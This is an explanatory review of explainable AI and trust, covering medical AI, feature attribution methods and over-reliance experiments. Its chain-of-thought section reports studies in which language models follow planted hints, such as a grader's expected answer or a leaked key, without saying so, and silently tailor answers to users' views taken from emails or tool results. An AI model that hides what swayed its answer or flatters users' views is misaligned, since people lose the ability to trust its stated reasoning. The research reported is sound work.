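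They also underrate explanations as evidence. The COVID-19 detectors passed their developers' tests, and explanation methods then helped show that the detectors relied on shortcuts. If finding a shortcut is evidence against a system, a competent search that finds none must be some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the method is at finding shortcuts. So explanations can add to a user's justified trust, though usually less than a large and varied test would.

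### Trusting the doctor and the AI together

Ferrario and Loi are more hopeful about the public's trust. Patients usually have to decide whether to trust a physician who uses an AI system, rather than the system by itself, and Ferrario and Loi treat physician and AI as a single unit, the "AI-user dyad". Explanations can make this unit more reliable by helping the physician monitor the AI.

In Ferrario and Loi's example, an experienced dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. The dermatologist is inclined to follow his own judgment, but he knows that the system is on average more accurate than physicians with his experience. He then looks at an explanation that highlights the pixels that contributed most to the system's answer, and rejects the answer because those pixels are far from the lesion. Monitoring the system this closely is a sign of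 limited trust in it, but it gives his patient a better reason to trust the diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi accept the consequence that the public can trust AI only if it trusts at least some users not to trust AI fully.

The example is favourable to explanations, however. If the system had been wrong and the highlighted pixels had been on the lesion, the same kind of explanation might have led the dermatologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that whether physicians make better decisions with explanations than without them is an empirical question.

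They suggest that patients can meanwhile treat explainability as a rough sign that a physician and an AI system work well together. Direct evidence about a particular physician is hard to collect, and hospitals are unlikely to publish it because bad results would bring stigma. They are probably right about individual physicians, but researchers can measure how well physicians work with an AI system on average. The Swedish breast-screening trial did so for radiologists who used an opaque system. Where such a trial exists, patients have little need to rely on explainability as a sign.

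### The unquestioning attitude

Narayanan and Tan (2023), in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, present their argument as a natural extension of Ferrario and Loi's. Ferrario and Loi ask when explanations produce trust, while Narayanan and Tan ask whether explanations are still useful once people trust the system. Narayanan and Tan take their idea of trust from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose account is also the basis for Baron's example of the climber and the rope.

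Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that trusting something means not questioning that it will do its job. A person who trusts something is disposed both to accept immediately that it will work and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. For example, someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, testing every step. On a pavement, the same person trusts the ground and thinks about something else.

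Nguyen once survived a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control. Afterwards, his opinion of other drivers did not change and he relied on them just as much, but he could not stop worrying about them. He concludes that he had lost his trust in them. He also thinks people need trust because their attention is limited. For example, a climber who trusts the rope can concentrate on the climb.

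Narayanan and Tan argue that explanations require the opposite attitude to trust, because they improve decisions only if the decision-maker monitors the system and thinks critically about the explanation. A hospital that wants its clinicians to use explanations and also trust the software is therefore asking them both to question it and not to question it. Atf and Lewis repeat the point, but for them full trust means only "not constantly doubting AI". A clinician could meet that much weaker demand while reading one explanation in twenty.

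The tension also affects only people who use explanations to make decisions. As Narayanan and Tan note, explanations can help people subject to a decision contest it and help investigators trace what went wrong after a malfunction. Neither use requires the clinician to have doubted the system beforehand.

### A clinician who stops reading

Suppose a clinician starts using a program that classifies skin lesions. She reads the explanation for each of the first hundred cases, finds nothing wrong, and from then on accepts the outputs without reading the explanations.

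On Ferrario and Loi's account, she trusts the program little during the first hundred cases and a lot afterwards. Whether the later trust is justified depends on what else she learned. If laboratory results confirmed the program's answer for all hundred patients, its track record supports her trust. If she saw only the explanations, Ferrario and Loi would say her trust is unjustified, because a plausible explanation does not tell her how often the program is right.

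A hundred correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A program that is wrong in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of answering a hundred correctly, and one that is wrong in 3% of cases still has a chance of about 5%. With so short a record, it would help to know that the program had used the lesion every time.

The result of Jacovi and colleagues' experiment depends on when the researchers change the program. If they had made it much worse before the first case, the clinician would probably have noticed and never come to trust it, so her trust seems warranted. If they make it worse after the hundredth case, she will go on trusting it for some time without noticing, so her trust seems unwarranted. The definition does not specify which change counts. The sensible conclusion is that trust can be warranted at first and stop being so as the program or the patients change. Jacovi and colleagues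 quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but becomes sceptical again after every upgrade. The clinician could likewise go back to reading explanations for a while after each update.

She never has to hold Narayanan and Tan's two attitudes at once, because she questions the program first and trusts it afterwards. Nguyen explicitly allows trust to follow questioning in this way. He describes a training method for beginning climbers who know that modern ropes do not break in normal use but are still afraid. They jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them and they stop thinking about the rope.

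But Narayanan and Tan's practical worry remains. If the program makes a mistake in case 140 that the explanation would have revealed, the clinician will miss it. The hospital may wrongly believe that a human is checking every case.

### Trust in degrees

One way to ease the tension is to allow that trust comes in degrees. Nguyen treats trust as a disposition, which can be stronger or weaker and can survive an occasional doubt. He might question what a friend says about the cast of one film and still trust that friend about films. He also separates doubts about a thing in general from doubts about what it does on a particular occasion. A psychologist who studies the failings of memory still trusts her own if she doesn't question her memory of what she had for breakfast. By the same reasoning, a clinician could take part in a yearly audit of the program and accept its outputs on ordinary days.

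She could also read explanations only when an output looks odd. This is probably how most people would like to use them, but she will tend to miss errors that look ordinary, because on Nguyen's account people need more evidence to start questioning something they trust. The dermatologist looked at the explanation because the system's output had contradicted him. If the output had matched a mistake of his own, he would have had no reason to look.

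Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, defines trust as a matter of degree. He treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is. Trust is higher when users put less effort into monitoring the system and when they are more confident that it will succeed. Ferrario wants reliance to be appropriate and efficient, and to result from what the system can actually do.

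His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all rely on the system appropriately. But Bob keeps consulting the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him a special interface for inspecting the system. He trusts the system less than his colleagues do, because he puts in far more effort to get the same result. Even if the hospital's rules require him to make certain checks, his trust can still rise as he becomes more confident.

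One drawback of Ferrario's view is that anyone who relies on a system counts as trusting it to some degree. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behaviour. A nurse who has to follow a scheduling program she thinks is poor would trust it a little on Ferrario's view, but on theirs she might only be acting as if she trusted it.

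### Checking now, trusting later

Ferrario and Loi (2022) considered the objection that checking can build trust that later makes checking unnecessary. They replied that monitoring an interaction cannot raise trust in that same interaction, and that explanations could raise trust in later interactions only if they led engineers to make the system more reliable and tests confirmed the improvement.

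Ferrario's later view allows more than that. When Bob studies the system's technical details, he spends effort and so trusts it less for the moment, but what he learns may justify relying on it later with little or no monitoring, even if the system hasn't changed. Ferrario proposes comparing an ordinary AI system with one that also generates counterfactual explanations. The explanations might lower trust at first, because reading them takes effort, but raise it over repeated use. He acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested his way of measuring trust. Still, his later view is more convincing, because people can learn that a system is reliable without making it more reliable.

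This supports the clinician's decision to stop reading explanations after a while if she learned something from them about how reliable the program is, but not if she stopped just because a hundred of them sounded reasonable.

### One person checks so that another can trust

Narayanan and Tan suggest a different solution, in which some people question the system and others trust it. Ferrario and Loi's physician and patient already divide the work this way. Jacovi and colleagues also allow it, since an expert's opinion of a system can give other people extrinsic trust in it. The hospital that had months to ask questions could study explanations before buying the program and again after each update, so that its doctors could rely on the program during a ten-minute consultation.

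The hospital's checks can show whether the program tends to make mistakes with certain kinds of patient, but they cannot catch a mistake about an individual patient during treatment. If doctors are supposed to catch those mistakes, they have to keep questioning the program, so they again face the tension between trusting it and checking it.

The patient's trust also depends on the checks taking place. Patients cannot see whether their clinician still reads the explanations, so if she stopped, they would go on trusting her despite having lost one of their reasons to. Ferrario and Loi suggest that new institutions could audit how physicians and AI systems perform together, but they wonder whether such controls are compatible with high public trust, as O'Neill did about controls in general. The audits would, however, give patients a reason for trust that does not depend on each clinician's habits.

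## Does an explanation show what the system actually did?

The clinician who read a hundred explanations could learn from them how the program works only if they were faithful. An unfaithful explanation describes a process the program didn't use, so it gives no reason to trust the program, however sensible it sounds. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) recounts Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader. Users can judge plausibility by reading an explanation, but they usually have no way to judge whether it is faithful.

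### Two models with the same record

Suppose a hospital measures each patient's temperature with two sensors that always agree, and records both readings as degrees above normal. One model calculates a risk score by doubling the first reading, and another does so by adding the two readings. If both sensors read x, both models give 2x, so no test on the hospital's past data can tell them apart.

| | Doubles the first reading | Adds the two readings |
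|---|---|---|
| Output when both sensors read x | 2x | 2x |
| Contribution of each reading | (2x, 0) | (x, x) |
| Output when the sensors read 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Output when the sensors read 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is a feature attribution, and it differs between the models even though their track records are identical. This difference matters when a sensor fails. If the second sensor drops to 0 while the patient is 1 degree above normal, the first model still outputs 2, but the second outputs 1. A hospital with faithful attributions would have known in advance which sensors its model depended on. An unfaithful explanation that gave (x, x) for both models would have hidden the difference, as the track records did.

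### How attributions are computed

The methods behind SHAP start from a baseline that represents no information about the case, such as an average patient. They then switch the inputs one at a time from the baseline to their actual values and record how much each switch changes the output. Because these changes can depend on the order of the switches, the full calculation averages them over all possible orders. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so in practice programs use shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

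If the baseline for both sensors is 0, then in the model that doubles the first reading, changing that reading from 0 to x adds 2x to the output and changing the other adds nothing, in either order. In the model that adds the readings, each change adds x. The order matters when inputs interact. If an alarm outputs 1 only when a patient has both a fever and a cough, the symptom added second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 1/2.

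LIME generates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies that closely resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For images, occlusion covers one patch at a time with a grey square and measures how much the output changes.

All these methods need a substitute for a missing input, and the choice of substitute can determine the result. Using 0 for one sensor and x for the other describes a patient who never appears in the hospital's data. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by filling in a realistic value given the inputs already known. If the first sensor reads x, the realistic value for the second is also x. In both models, the first switch then takes the output from 0 to 2x and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each reading gets x, so the attribution is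 (x, x) for both models and no longer distinguishes them.

This version correctly measures how much knowing each reading helps predict the output, rather than which readings the formula uses. But a user who sees two equal bars is unlikely to know which of these they show.

### Attributions that disagree

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) summarises two discouraging early tests of attribution methods. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods ranked the importance of inputs no better than chance. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues found that seven ways of making saliency maps for chest X-rays all did significantly worse than radiologists. The second result is harder to interpret, because a map that misses the disease may accurately reflect a network that also missed it.

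Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports median correlations below 0.5 between the methods' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, so a better method will not end the disagreement.

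*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is only apparent, because methods with different baselines, or different ways of replacing missing inputs, compute different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlated inputs are enough to cause such differences even when the inputs do not interact, as in the sensor example. A single method's results can also depend on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites earlier work in which changing the size of the grey square moved the highlighted areas.

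This is a good defence of the methods, but it does not help users much. Someone who asks why they were refused a loan gets an answer that depends on settings they have never heard of. Sometimes the consequences are serious. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* notes that correlations between inputs can make a model seem to depend on race when it depends on age.

Attributions also vary when the method stays the same and the model changes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP attributions where all five made the same prediction. Four of the models used decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. In data on defendants scored by COMPAS,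 SHAP attributed a high-risk prediction mainly to prior convictions for a tree-based model and mainly to age for logistic regression.

Both explanations could be faithful, since the models may work differently, as the two sensor models do. But Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for logistic regression, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in method. On five of the datasets, LIME's explanations of the tree-based models still agreed more with each other than with its explanations of logistic regression, but the gap was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP.

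### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, users do not know which 10% it gets wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* adds that explanations tend to be least accurate close to a model's decision boundary, where people most need them.

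Both sensor models are interpretable. Anyone who reads the two formulas can see which sensors matter, without choosing a baseline.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. Her general reason is that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely at least one is simple.

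An explanation can leave things out without being false, so the argument about faithfulness proves less than it seems to. The attribution (2x, 0) omits the first model's formula but correctly shows that the second sensor made no difference. Rudin's remaining point is that users cannot tell a merely incomplete explanation from a false one by looking at it.

The dispute over accuracy is harder to settle. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, presents the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a fact and suggests accepting slightly lower accuracy where the stakes are high. Thackshanaramana's results seem to support a trade-off, since logistic regression was right in 79.2% of test cases on average and the best tree-based model in 82.7%, a difference of 35 errors per 1,000 cases. However, all the models used default settings, whereas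 Rudin recommends searching for the best simple model. Logistic regression was also not always interpretable, because some of the datasets had hundreds of inputs and nobody can follow a weighted sum of 856 terms.

Rudin's claim is weakest for images and text. A scorecard cannot classify a mammogram from its pixels. Her group has built networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples, but a neural network still computes the similarity in a way people cannot follow. The claim is plausible for tables of meaningful quantities, and developers can easily test it there by building a simple model and a complex one and comparing them. Experts also have a chance to find mistakes in the simple model, as doctors did with a model for pneumonia risk.

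### What written reasoning leaves out

For open-ended questions, there is no interpretable model to use instead, but language models often give users written reasoning, called a chain of thought. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

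In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

These rates depend heavily on the checking method. The main judge was a language model that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

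| What the hint said | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

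The two procedures can give different results for the professor's opinion. A model's reasoning can contain a mention of the professor, a statement that the problem will be considered afresh, and then an argument for the professor's answer. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a reader would probably conclude that the opinion had made no difference.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases, which probably overlap with Young's. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

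Few real users type such blatant hints, but many let an AI assistant read their email. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included clues to the user's views. The clues were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and they came either in the user's message or through a tool the model had apparently called. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the clue.

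In all 15 models, when the answer matched the user's views, the reasoning was less likely to include a stated intention to tailor it if the clue to those views was raw material rather than a summary. The same was true if the clue came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name their sources and say how each shaped the answer did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool and message in silent tailoring, where no intention to tailor is stated, for seven models and widened it for four. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent tailoring to the user's message became more common.

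Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted clues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents cases in answers to ordinary factual and mathematical questions, but describes these cases as rare and most reasoning as faithful.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so omitting the hint does not prove that the reasons given were false. The same objection applies to Rudin's argument about post-hoc explanations.

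Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and put it through two other tests. One replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots, the other makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step, and both check whether the answer changes. By these standards, more than half of the failed texts counted as faithful in some models. They also found that a hint's effect on the answer passed partly through the text, even when the text did not mention the hint.

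That last result means the reasoning did help to produce the answer, but the hint had already changed the reasoning, so the result shouldn't reassure a reader. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the hint acts as a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. Each sentence might look reasonable, while the text as a whole favours an answer for an unstated reason.

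Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning texts for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint rose to almost 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. For two less conspicuous hints, generating more texts made little difference in these models. A user normally reads one text, so the rate for a single text is the relevant one. The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, but the results of the two other tests held when the researchers kept only texts with no words from the hint.

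The tests conflict because nobody can observe faithfulness directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. In the sensor example, the formulas are known, so anyone can check an attribution against them. For a large language model, researchers have only indirect tests, and each measures something slightly different.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

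In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people with university degrees to read the reasoning of two models on school mathematics problems. In each of 50 questions, participants saw a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change it. They were right 29% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a significant difference.

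In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. The correct choice was a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step, although the natural choice is the earlier sentence that states the length.

That example also shows a limit of the experiment, because the original problem also gave the length and the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about a medical study that removed single steps, noting that the method cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one whose content appears elsewhere. Participants may therefore have understood the argument well and still failed to predict the effect of a deletion.

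In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restart a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning, instead of deleting parts of it, and count how often the model reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at two steps that it might have made a mistake. The first step had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than chance at finding the ones that mattered, but far worse than the best performance possible with the data.

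Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning texts contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, compared with 15% with a hint. In most of the hinted cases, the answer was practically settled before the model wrote out its reasoning.

### What convincing reasoning is worth

If a model's reasoning does not mention an influence, that is some evidence that the influence played no part, and the rates above give a rough idea of how much. Suppose that a hint sways 250 answers out of 1,000, which is within the range Young found, and that the reasoning acknowledges it in 70% of those cases and in no others. Then 825 texts do not acknowledge the hint, and it swayed 75 of those answers. The absence of an acknowledgment therefore lowers the probability that the hint swayed an answer from 25% to 9%. For a model that acknowledges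 the hint in only 40% of the swayed cases, the probability falls only to 17%. This calculation does not depend on how convincing the text is, and most users do not know their model's rate or which influences to look for.

An acknowledgement in a model's written reasoning is more informative than an omission. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* therefore concludes that written reasoning is better suited to flagging unreliable answers than to certifying good ones.

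Unfaithful reasoning can still justify an answer if the reader can check it. Someone who verifies every step of a mathematical proof has good grounds to believe the result, whatever process produced the text. But the case for voting a particular way on refugees, or for a diagnosis that weighs several symptoms, consists largely of judgements that most readers cannot verify. A reader who accepts such a case because it sounds right is relying on the model's judgement, and needs to know what influenced that judgement.

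## Do explanations make people trust AI, and trust it when it is right?

Most readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, but reading one may still change how much they trust a system, which of its outputs they accept, or both. A loan officer who trusts a program more because of an explanation makes better decisions only if she accepts more of its right outputs without accepting too many more of its wrong ones.

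### How closely trust follows explainability

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.20 is small. Its square is 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. If both follow a bell curve, trust is above average in about 56% of the cases where explainability is above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

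The studies behind this average also differ widely in their results. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from one study to the next and estimates its average. They report an I-squared of 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance error from testing a limited number of people. They also report a tau-squared of 0.009, which is the variance of the true correlations and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within about two standard deviations of the average, or roughly between 0.01 and 0.38.

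So explainability has almost nothing to do with trust in some settings and is moderately related to it in others. The interval of 0.174 to 0.218 describes only the average, so a bank can't use it to predict how strongly the two will be related among its own loan officers. Other factors can matter more than explainability. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner of a digital platform in Vienna that showed people their carbon footprints. Users appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the platform mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company.

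The meta-analysis has several weaknesses. Atf and Lewis call the same correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" or "low" in others, though on the scale they cite anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. They also give two Z-values for it, 17.126 and 7.68. A Z-value is roughly an estimate divided by its standard error, and only 17.126 fits the published interval. Their treatment of qualitative research is a more serious problem. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but write that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They do not explain how they obtained correlations from those studies.

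It is also unclear whether explainability causes trust. Atf and Lewis do not separate experiments, in which researchers decide who gets an explanation, from surveys, in which people rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it. People who are inclined to trust technology may give high ratings to both. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found signs of this. People's general tendency to trust automated systems correlated at 0.42 with how useful they found the explanations and at 0.77 with how much they trusted the system. These two correlations alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between finding the explanations useful and trusting the system, even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

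The average of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that adding explanations to a system would make people trust it more, and no evidence that the added trust would be justified.

### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts every answer. Another accepts 72 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts selectively |
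|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 0% | 10% |
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 30% |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 86 |

The selective user gets 86 decisions right because she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 14 wrong ones. She relies on the system less than the other user but gets more decisions right.

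Suppose the designers add explanations and she finds them convincing. She accepts 4 more of the right answers and 8 more of the wrong ones. This raises her acceptance rate from 78% to 90%, but she gets only 82 decisions right. Anyone who measured only her trust or how often she agreed with the system would conclude that the explanations had worked.

More trust can lead to better decisions. If the system were right 95 times in 100, a user who accepted every answer would make 95 correct decisions, while one who still rejected 10% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones would make only 89. The two strategies do equally well when the system is right 87.5% of the time, because the second user then rejects as many right answers as wrong ones.

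Measuring over-reliance this way can exaggerate the system's influence. The selective user accepted 6 wrong answers, but she might have given 4 of them without any help, in which case the system misled her only twice. Many researchers therefore ask people to answer alone first. When the person and the system disagree, they count how often people switch if the system is right and how often they keep their own answer if that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used these newer measures and ten used the simpler ones. Twenty of the 22 tested laypeople or online workers, so the results may not carry over to professionals.

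### Explanations that persuade either way

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first large experiments to measure how explanations affect decisions as well as trust. More than 1,500 people took part, with about 100 in each group. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI system was correct on about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy without help. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and stated confidence, and some groups also saw explanations.

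With the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence. When LIME also highlighted the most influential words, the figure was 88%. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy for the books or the law questions either. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

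The law questions suggest why. Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. Participants read the argument for whichever answer the AI recommended. A competent argument for a wrong answer can persuade people, and language models now write such arguments easily.

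For the beer reviews, a researcher also picked out convincing phrases by hand. More participants found these explanations useful than the automatic ones (53% compared with 38%), but their decisions were not significantly better.

The book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

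### Chatbots that explain

A user who does not understand an explanation could ask about it, so a conversation might work better than a fixed display. He and colleagues tested this with 306 people, who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person judged ten applicants, first alone and then again after seeing the answers of an AI system that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the answers. The other four could also explore explanations, including SHAP attributions and counterfactuals, through one of these:

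- a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation;
- a chatbot that offered a fixed menu of questions;
- a similar chatbot that also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own;
- a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, and answered questions in the user's own words.

| | Agreed with the AI | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
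|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 74% | 70% | 24% | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 14% | 65% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 89% | 87% | 10% | 67% | 23% |
| Chatbot with prompts | 85% | 85% | 15% | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 93% | 13% | 63% | 11% |

The figures for over-reliance and under-reliance follow from those for agreement and correct decisions, because there were only two possible answers. In the GPT-4 group, for example, people on average agreed with the AI on about 8.9 of ten applicants and decided correctly on about 6.3, so they must have accepted about 6.1 of the AI's seven right answers and 2.8 of its three wrong ones.

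Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose, so the share of correct decisions did not change significantly. All five groups did worse than the 70% they would have achieved by accepting every AI answer. The group without explanations took 22 minutes on average, while the GPT-4 group took 62.

The last column shows the clearest harm. When people first gave the right answer and the AI then gave the wrong one, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time, while those with the GPT-4 chatbot did so only 11% of the time. Each person saw at most three such cases, so individual figures are rough, but the difference between the groups is large. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group after the others, so comparisons with it are somewhat less reliable.

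He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do. They did not test this directly, but some of their results are consistent with it. They asked participants to name the three most important features and compared the answers with SHAP's ranking. By this measure, the GPT-4 group understood the system worst of the groups that had explanations. Across participants, measured understanding correlated with accuracy at 0.33, while people's own sense of how well they understood the features correlated with it at only 0.05. How well people feel they understand an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it has helped them.

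### Answering before the AI does

Some researchers think people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's, because this makes them think for themselves. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this approach reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Raees and Papangelis count such methods among the few that have helped, and they list explanations based on features or on similar examples as having no effect.

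Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite when people answered before seeing the AI's prediction. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others made their own prediction first. In each group, some also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction. The AI was right about 11 students and wrong about 4.

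People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions. Spillner and colleagues found this surprising, since people who did not care about the task could have kept their first answer. They conclude that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

On average, participants accepted about nine of the AI's 11 right predictions and two of its four wrong ones. Accepting nine right predictions and rejecting two wrong ones gave them about 11 correct decisions, as many as if they had accepted every prediction.

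Explanations raised people's reported trust under one procedure and lowered it under the other. Among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Such differences in procedure may partly explain why the studies in the meta-analysis vary so much.

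The experiment could not show whether explanations help people find a system's weak points, because the AI had no systematic weakness to find. No real model made the predictions. The researchers chose the AI's mistakes at random and used a set of rules to produce the explanations. The students' futures were also not at stake, so participants may have taken less care than a real support office would.

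### Explanations of wrong scores

Many users adjust an output instead of accepting or rejecting it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied this with 218 people who rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%. Three of the estimates were accurate, meaning they agreed with the ratings of six graduate students of organisational psychology. The researchers set the other three 40% too low.

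Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had raised or lowered the estimate. When an estimate was too low, the bars were too, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have noticed the mistake. For example, one chart showed an applicant's English and final grade lowering the estimate, although the CV described fluent English and an above-average grade.

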